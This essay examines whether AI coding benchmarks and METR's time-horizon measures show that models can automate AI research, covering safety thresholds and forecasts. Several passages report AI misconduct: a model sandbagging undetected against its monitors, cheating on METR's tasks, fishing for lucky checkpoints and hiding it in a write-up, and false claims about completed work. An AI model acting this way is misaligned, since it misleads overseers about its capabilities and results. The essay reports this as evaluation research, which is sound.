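MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024, consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent gets the data and the competition's description, trains a model and submits predictions. The benchmark compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard and awards any bronze, silver or gold medal that a person with the same score would have earned. The best setup of 2024 used OpenAI's o1-preview and won at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions. The agent has to choose a method and learn from failed experiments, which SWE-bench rarely requires, but the organizers have already picked the problem, the data and the measure of success.

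PaperBench, which followed in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent must write all the code itself, without seeing the authors' code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 small requirements, which an AI judge checks. The best agent at release, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The tasks are much longer than SWE-bench's, but the agent still doesn't have to think of the research idea or decide whether it is worth testing.

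OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro in July, and both times it connected the decision to this framework. In July, it warned that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (the arguments that a model is safe enough to release) and misdirect research.

### Anthropic's hard subset

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In May 2025, Anthropic listed a "hard subset" of SWE-bench Verified among the autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

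Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the subset as one of many tests, alongside tasks such as speeding up low-level code, forecasting time series, training a language model, training a four-legged robot and writing a compiler. Anthropic also surveyed its own staff about using the model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published in February 2026, still included the subset.

Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems from METR, to assess the AI research ability of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

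Using only hard tasks makes sense for this purpose, since completing a 15-minute fix is weak evidence that a model could replace a researcher. But only 45 of Verified's tasks have time estimates above an hour, so a score of 50% on them has a standard error of about 7 points. Running each task many times removes some of the luck in a model's attempts, but not the uncertainty from having so few tasks.

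### Why a low score counts for more than a high one

A model that could automate AI research would have to be good at fixing code, because research code often breaks. A model that does badly on a fair test of code repair is therefore unlikely to have this more dangerous ability, and safety assessors call this inference "ruling out" a capability. A high score does not show that a model can automate research, since it may still be unable to choose a research question or notice that an experiment is pointless.

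GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a high score on SWE-bench Verified does not establish High capability in self-improvement. The model resolved nearly all of the benchmark's tasks, including the long ones, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached that level.

A high score still matters because it removes a reason for reassurance. OpenAI reasoned this way about hacking in 2026, when it announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company tightened security once it decided that Astra might reach the Critical level, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new rules. A false alarm can therefore interrupt a developer's work unnecessarily.

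Measurement faults affect the two kinds of error differently. In this example, a developer tests 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous ability, and investigates any that score above a set bar. With a fair test, 95% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones clear the bar. That leaves one dangerous model and 40 harmless ones below it, so a low scorer has a 1/41 chance of being dangerous, or about 2%. All the rates are invented, and the other rows use different pass rates to imitate two of SWE-bench's faults.

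| Test | Dangerous models above the bar | Harmless models above the bar | Chance that a low scorer is dangerous | Chance that a high scorer is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Overly strict | 60% | 30% | 13% | 33% |
| Memorized answers | 99% | 90% | 2% | 22% |

Overly strict tests do the most harm here. They make a low score about five times less reassuring, because eight dangerous models now score below the threshold instead of one. The developer could not tell from the scores that this had happened.

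With memorization, a low score is as reassuring as before, but it is rare. Only eight of the 80 harmless models score low, compared with 40 on the fair test, so the developer has to investigate the other 72. A high score in this example also barely changes the initial one-in-five chance that a model is dangerous.

An unsuitable scaffold or too little memory lowers a model's score and can give false reassurance, as overly strict tests do. Weak tests and answers found on the web raise scores and cause false alarms. A developer can reduce false reassurance by testing a model in its best scaffold, with generous resources and several attempts.

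### Both errors at once

On the hardest tasks in Verified, unfair tests and memorization are both at their worst. Suppose a developer takes a score below 50% on the 45 longest tasks as reassurance. Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges flagged unfair tests in 58% of the tasks over an hour, or about 26 of these. A programmer who fixed every issue correctly but passed none of the unfair tests would score

(45 − 26) / 45 ≈ 42%,

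and the developer would conclude that this programmer was not good enough to worry about.

That is the worst case. The top 30 leaderboard entries passed 31% of the flagged tasks across Verified, and at that rate the programmer would pass eight more and reach 60%. But memorization inflates scores. When *BenchChecker* excluded the tasks it classed as contaminated, every leading entry lost more than a fifth of its score on the one-to-four-hour tasks, which would reduce a score of 55% to less than 44%. With errors this large in both directions, a score near the bar can't show whether a model is above it.

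A different problem is that the newest models score too high for the subset to rule anything out. It was most useful when models did badly. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved only 14% of the one-to-four-hour tasks. Even if unfair tests had blocked it on half of them, it would still have failed most of the rest.

A low score is also reassuring only if the model was trying. In adversarial tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted on coding tasks. Still, the possibility weakens any safety argument based on a model's failures, and better-written hidden tests would not help.

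### The tests that replaced them

OpenAI replaced its self-improvement tests with the launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its older tests had developed the same faults as SWE-bench, even though OpenAI had built them itself. Scores on one, Monorepo-Bench, were nearing the ceiling. Another, OPQA, turned out to include problems that no model could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI introduced five tests in their place and used them again for GPT-6 Astra in September:

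| Test | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find and fix real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own chips |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a partly trained model in five hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning competition problems |

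The list includes a debugging test but neither SWE-bench Verified nor SWE-bench Pro. The test has 41 bugs that took experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%), which OpenAI said was still below its indicative threshold for High. Because the test has so few bugs, the standard error is over 6 percentage points.

This test is much better evidence about research than SWE-bench is. Its bugs are private, come from the work that the threshold is about, and took longer to fix. For most of them, however, someone already knew that the experiment had gone wrong. In six other tasks, the agent has to rediscover misaligned behavior or a faulty training environment without being told what to look for, which requires more of the judgment that a researcher working alone would need.

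The NanoGPT test gives the agent one high-end graphics processor and asks it to reach a target level of quality in as little training time as possible. Its score is the share of the original time saved:

score = (*t*<sub>baseline</sub> − *t*<sub>trial</sub>) / *t*<sub>baseline</sub>,

with anything below zero counted as zero. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains the model in about 28% of the original time, or 3.6 times as fast. An agent that beat this would have outdone skilled people at a real research task. But a training run on one processor is tiny, and OpenAI cautions that success does not show an ability to plan and operate the huge runs that produce frontier models.

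In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent receives a model that has learned from raw text but has had little further training. It must choose data and a training method to raise the model's score on a target benchmark. OpenAI compares the result with a version of the model already trained to follow instructions. If the starting model scores 30, the instruction-trained version 70 and the agent's version 60, the agent earns (60 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.75. The score is capped at 1, so the test cannot measure how far an agent has surpassed the instruction-trained version. An AI judge gives zero to any attempt it considers cheating, such as training on the test questions. GPT-5.6 Sol beat its predecessor on this test but, according to OpenAI, often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

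MLE-Bench Revised keeps the most informative problems from the 2024 version and adds new ones from 2025 and 2026. An agent can now submit up to three times and see how it did on the hidden data, so it can learn from its mistakes. OpenAI now uses extra computing power to generate a range of strong solutions, then ranks the agent's solution against them. This separates strong models better but no longer directly compares agents with people.

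OpenAI also asked METR, an outside evaluator, to assess GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected so much cheating on its software tasks that it did not consider its main measurement robust. Based on other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI suggested that training the model to be persistent may have led it to continue working in ways the tests did not allow.

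GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has released at the High level for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level, according to an OpenAI assessment quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess the High level from those included only for information. Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had crossed the threshold but doubted that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most.

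OpenAI also tracks its own research activity, which is closer to what the High threshold describes than any benchmark score. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that researchers were giving coding agents longer and more complex tasks. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with both wider use of Codex and more available computing power, so the agents' contribution to the rise cannot be determined from the count alone.

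## Forecasts of autonomous AI research

Safety assessors ask whether an existing model could automate AI research. Forecasters ask when some future model will, and many of them start from progress in coding. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is one example. The argument has four steps:

1. Models score higher on tests like SWE-bench.
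2. Agents can therefore do longer programming tasks on their own.
3. Programming is a large part of AI research.
4. AI research therefore speeds up, and the better models that result speed it up further.

Most of the rise in scores reflects real improvement, even after allowing for memorized answers and weak tests. The other steps in a forecast of autonomous AI research need evidence from outside SWE-bench, because its tasks are short and none of them is research.

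### How METR measures the length of a task

Most forecasts get their evidence on longer tasks from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. A longer one, making a trading strategy tester run 30 times as fast, is rated at eight hours.

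METR paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and collected over 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

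*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). An agent with a horizon of two hours would then have these chances:

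| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 120 / (120 + 30) = 80% |
| 2 hours | 120 / (120 + 120) = 50% |
| 8 hours | 120 / (120 + 480) = 20% |

METR instead starts with observed success rates and finds the *h* and β that fit them best. The agent in this example can do 30-minute tasks with 80% reliability, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. For real models, Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The gap matters for autonomy because someone who leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to succeed much more than half the time.

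A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

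The human times come from people who were new to the code. When METR tested a small set of its own pull requests, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any one model's time horizon.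 However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the growth rate as well as the horizons.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), another reanalysis, found that the time a task takes humans predicts fairly well how hard it is for AI. But the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, which a single smooth curve cannot capture. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks have time estimates in or near that range.

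### The same method applied to SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues also computed time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using developers' reported scores and the time estimates from OpenAI's 2024 review. The horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Over a year, doubling every 143 days multiplies the horizon by about 6, while doubling every 70 days multiplies it by about 37, so the two sets of tasks give very different forecasts.

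The time estimates may explain the difference. OpenAI's reviewers imagined an engineer who already knew the code, while METR timed people who didn't. A newcomer needs time to learn the code even for a tiny fix, so the estimates could be much too low for easy tasks and only somewhat too low for hard ones.

Suppose easy tasks are estimated at 5 minutes but take a contractor 40, and hard tasks are estimated at 2 hours but take 4. If models progress from the easy tasks to the hard ones in a year, their horizon grows 24-fold by the estimates (from 5 minutes to 120) and 6-fold by the contractors' times (from 40 minutes to 240). The same progress doubles the horizon every 80 days by the estimates but every 141 days by the contractors' times. The task times here are invented, but in the only direct evidence, METR's engineers also sometimes exceeded the estimates for easy tasks, taking up to 84 minutes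 on fixes estimated at under 15.

Other causes could have contributed. By 2024, models may have memorized some of the fixes, and developers were trying to raise their scores on this benchmark. Kwa and colleagues did not separate these effects from errors in the time estimates.

### The update of November 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

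In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that models would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 27 hours to 167 takes about 2.6 doublings, so at the new pace, models would reach 167 hours around September 2027.

But the 27-hour figure is for tasks that a computer can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes METR's tests on tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these results don't show a fixed limit.

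Earlier work gives some reason to expect the improvement to spread. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, but with very different horizons. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software could therefore have a much shorter one in other parts of a researcher's job, even if both are growing.

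### What AI 2027 took from benchmarks

The best-known forecast built on this kind of evidence is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, an AI company automates its coding, then automates its research, and then builds AI far more capable than people, all during 2027.

*Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. It uses two methods. One extends METR's time-horizon trend until the tasks are long enough to indicate a superhuman coder. The other, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from an estimate of when models will saturate RE-Bench and adds the time needed to get from there to real work.

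RE-Bench is METR's set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, each rated as eight hours of work. An agent tries to raise a numerical score, and METR compares the result with that of human experts who worked for about as long. The problems are much closer to AI research than SWE-bench's bug fixes, but someone has already chosen the problem and defined success. The forecasters defined saturation as the performance they expected from the best human.

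They then listed what a system at that level might still lack:

- the ability to do projects that take people much longer
- the ability to handle large, complex codebases
- the ability to work without feedback from outside
- the ability to manage several projects that affect one another
- skills specific to frontier AI development
- low enough cost and high enough speed
- anything else that makes real work harder than the benchmark

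SWE-bench substantially tests only one of these, the ability to handle a large codebase. Three sets of forecasters estimated how long closing the gaps would take without help from AI, and their medians added up to between 30 and 75 months. AI 2027 therefore did not treat a saturated benchmark as proof that a model could do the job. Its early dates depend on AI speeding up the research and shortening that time, so the gap estimates, which are mostly judgment, matter more than the benchmark. After a critic compared its forecasts, AI 2027 accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model.

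### How the SWE-bench forecasts turned out

AI 2027 also predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and calls this progress surprisingly slow. The gain was about a fifth of the one predicted.

Other forecasters made a similar mistake. In the AI 2025 forecasting survey, the median prediction for the end of the year was 88%, but the result was 81%. According to Epoch AI, forecasters expected a high score partly because reasoning models seemed well suited to these tasks, AI companies were working to raise their scores on this benchmark, and other benchmarks had saturated quickly once scores began to climb. Many therefore guessed near 90%, where they expected the benchmark to saturate.

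Both forecasts were above the 83.6% ceiling implied by OpenAI's 2026 audit, which the forecasters could not have known about. The ceiling may help explain the miss at the end of 2025, when the best score was just below it. It can't explain much of AI 2027's miss, since 74.5% was about nine points below the ceiling.

The best score passed 85% by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%. AI 2027's prediction was about nine months late.

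The 2025 SWE-bench delay turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of the scenario. When the forecasters graded it in early 2026, they put overall progress on their quantitative predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of a path they had originally published, which contained an error. By November, they thought that AI was speeding up AI research by more than the scenario had predicted for that date.

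### How much of AI research is programming

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that a system that could solve the engineering evaluations of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

How much AI coding speeds up research depends on how much of the work is programming. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project takes 50% + 5% = 55% as long as before, a speedup of 1.8 times. Even instant programming would only double the pace. Researchers could gain more by changing how they work, for example by trying ideas that used to be too laborious to code, but they also need computing power to run the experiments. When Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold gain in coding, the AI Futures Project concluded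 that research as a whole had sped up by much less.

No one has a good estimate of how much of AI research is programming. Epoch AI has divided an AI company's research into a list of over sixty tasks, which it calls a first attempt, and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. If researchers kept such ratings up to date, forecasters could extrapolate the share of research tasks that AI can do, which is closer to what they want to know than a coding score.

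### Giving agents a research question

In 2026, several groups tested agents on research directly instead of inferring their research ability from coding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers, and the papers' authors graded the results.

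Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for experiments. The researchers scored the two finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced a formatted paper.

The agents' judgment was much worse. One planned to spend 42 hours exploring different methods but settled on a single method after 5. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which the reviewer called "highly non-scientific". Both had AI reviewers that kept recommending rejection, often for the right reasons. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction, and finished with over half of their budget for model use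 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders might also have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the work and because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was not limited to one model or scaffold.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a narrower test with a measurable result. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced this method. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

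On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain. Epoch put the figure at 15% after correcting for the method's slower training and for gains outside the rules. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its write-up.

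GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the test was under way, and their training data probably included the paper. They did better but still fell short of the original result. Astra rebuilt part of the published method without saying so, and Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after some bad results. Knowing the idea was not enough, so a lack of original ideas does not fully explain the agents' difficulty. However, the comparison covers only one method, and another might have been easier to rediscover.

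*Into the Unknown* (2026), which gave nine agents open research problems from 15 papers, also found that false claims were common. Of the 135 submissions, 90 described something different from what their code did, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Six of the agents had no submission that passed all the integrity checks. GPT-6 Astra did best on a looser grade for near misses, which 4 of its 15 submissions (27%) received.

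This is a serious obstacle to agents working alone. An agent can still help a person who has to check every result, but the research can't go faster than that person can check.

### A test on which the model beat the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best evidence on the other side. It separates research judgment from programming by having the same coding agent carry out every experiment, while the model or person being tested only decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, close to the pace of METR's time horizons.

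This result would be hard to explain if only coding were improving. It is also more recent than the work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested Opus 4.8 rather than the later Opus 5.5. But calculating efficiency requires a defined measure of success, so the tasks still have a target. Experiments also give the model feedback, which it can use to correct a poor first guess.

Anthropic tested judgment without that feedback in a benchmark called TASTE, where a model has to pick which of two research proposals experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing. There are only 92 pairs, so this lead could be due to chance. Choosing good experiments to reach a known goal may be quite a different skill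 from recognizing which project is worth starting.

### Signs that research is already speeding up

A company's research could accelerate even if no agent can finish a paper alone. METR staff investigated this at Anthropic with unusual access to its records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes their estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

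In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI researchers it would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

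Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

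Some of the remaining evidence depends on benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, had earlier found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check, which makes it easier to train models on them, and Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much. If the index is weighted towards programming and mathematics, the doubled rate may overstate how much faster models are improving in general. Using it as evidence that AI can do research would then partly repeat the inference from coding scores to research ability.

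### Whether coding scores gave a useful warning

Coding scores rose before the changes that worried forecasters. In 2024, the researchers Owen interviewed predicted that AI that could solve engineering tests would speed up their field. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified then climbed from about a third to over 90%, agents learned to do programming projects that take people more than a day, and METR found research at Anthropic moving at about double its earlier pace. Agents can now do the engineering for a research paper unaided, and engineering is the part of research that these benchmarks come closest to testing. Even if the scores measured the danger inaccurately, someone who took them seriously in 2024 would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who dismissed them.

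Skeptics of the scores can accept all of this and still object that the benchmark gives agents the two things they find hardest in research, a bug report that states the problem and hidden tests that check the answer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed when they had to supply these themselves, choosing weak evidence and drawing conclusions it did not support. Even in ordinary coding, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the organization's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work.

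In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the author expected models to have time horizons of years or even decades on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This coding progress alone raised the author's probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but only from about 15% to just under 30%.

The early-warning interpretation has the better record so far, though that record rests more on coding progress in general than on SWE-bench, whose scores were a bad guide to timing. In 2024 they implied growth twice as fast as METR's own tasks did, and in 2025 their growth slowed shortly before research began to accelerate. The scores can't show whether the ability to choose problems and judge results will keep improving alongside coding.

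Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' experiment with newer models would help show whether coding ability predicts research ability. They plan to use more papers and include Opus 5 and Fable 5. Coding was a good leading indicator if the original authors begin to accept the agents' papers as coding ability rises, but not if models with 27-hour horizons still get scores of 1 and 2. METR's task of designing evaluations offers a similar check, since METR's staff can say whether they would use any of the results.

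InnovationEval needs more methods, all newer than the models' training data, to show whether the 15% was typical. TasteVal could be extended to let the model choose its own goal, with experts judging afterwards whether it was worth pursuing. If the model still outperformed the experts, that would weaken the claim that progress is limited to problems someone else has defined.

The most useful evidence from the companies would come from an experiment that randomly assigned research projects to teams with and without the latest models. Both groups would have the same computing power, and people who didn't know which team did the work would judge the results. Developers' reluctance to work without AI has spoiled one such trial of ordinary programming, so comparing the latest model with one from a year earlier may be more practical. If the newer model were far better at coding but the teams using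 it didn't produce better findings or produce them sooner, coding scores would be a poor basis for forecasting research.
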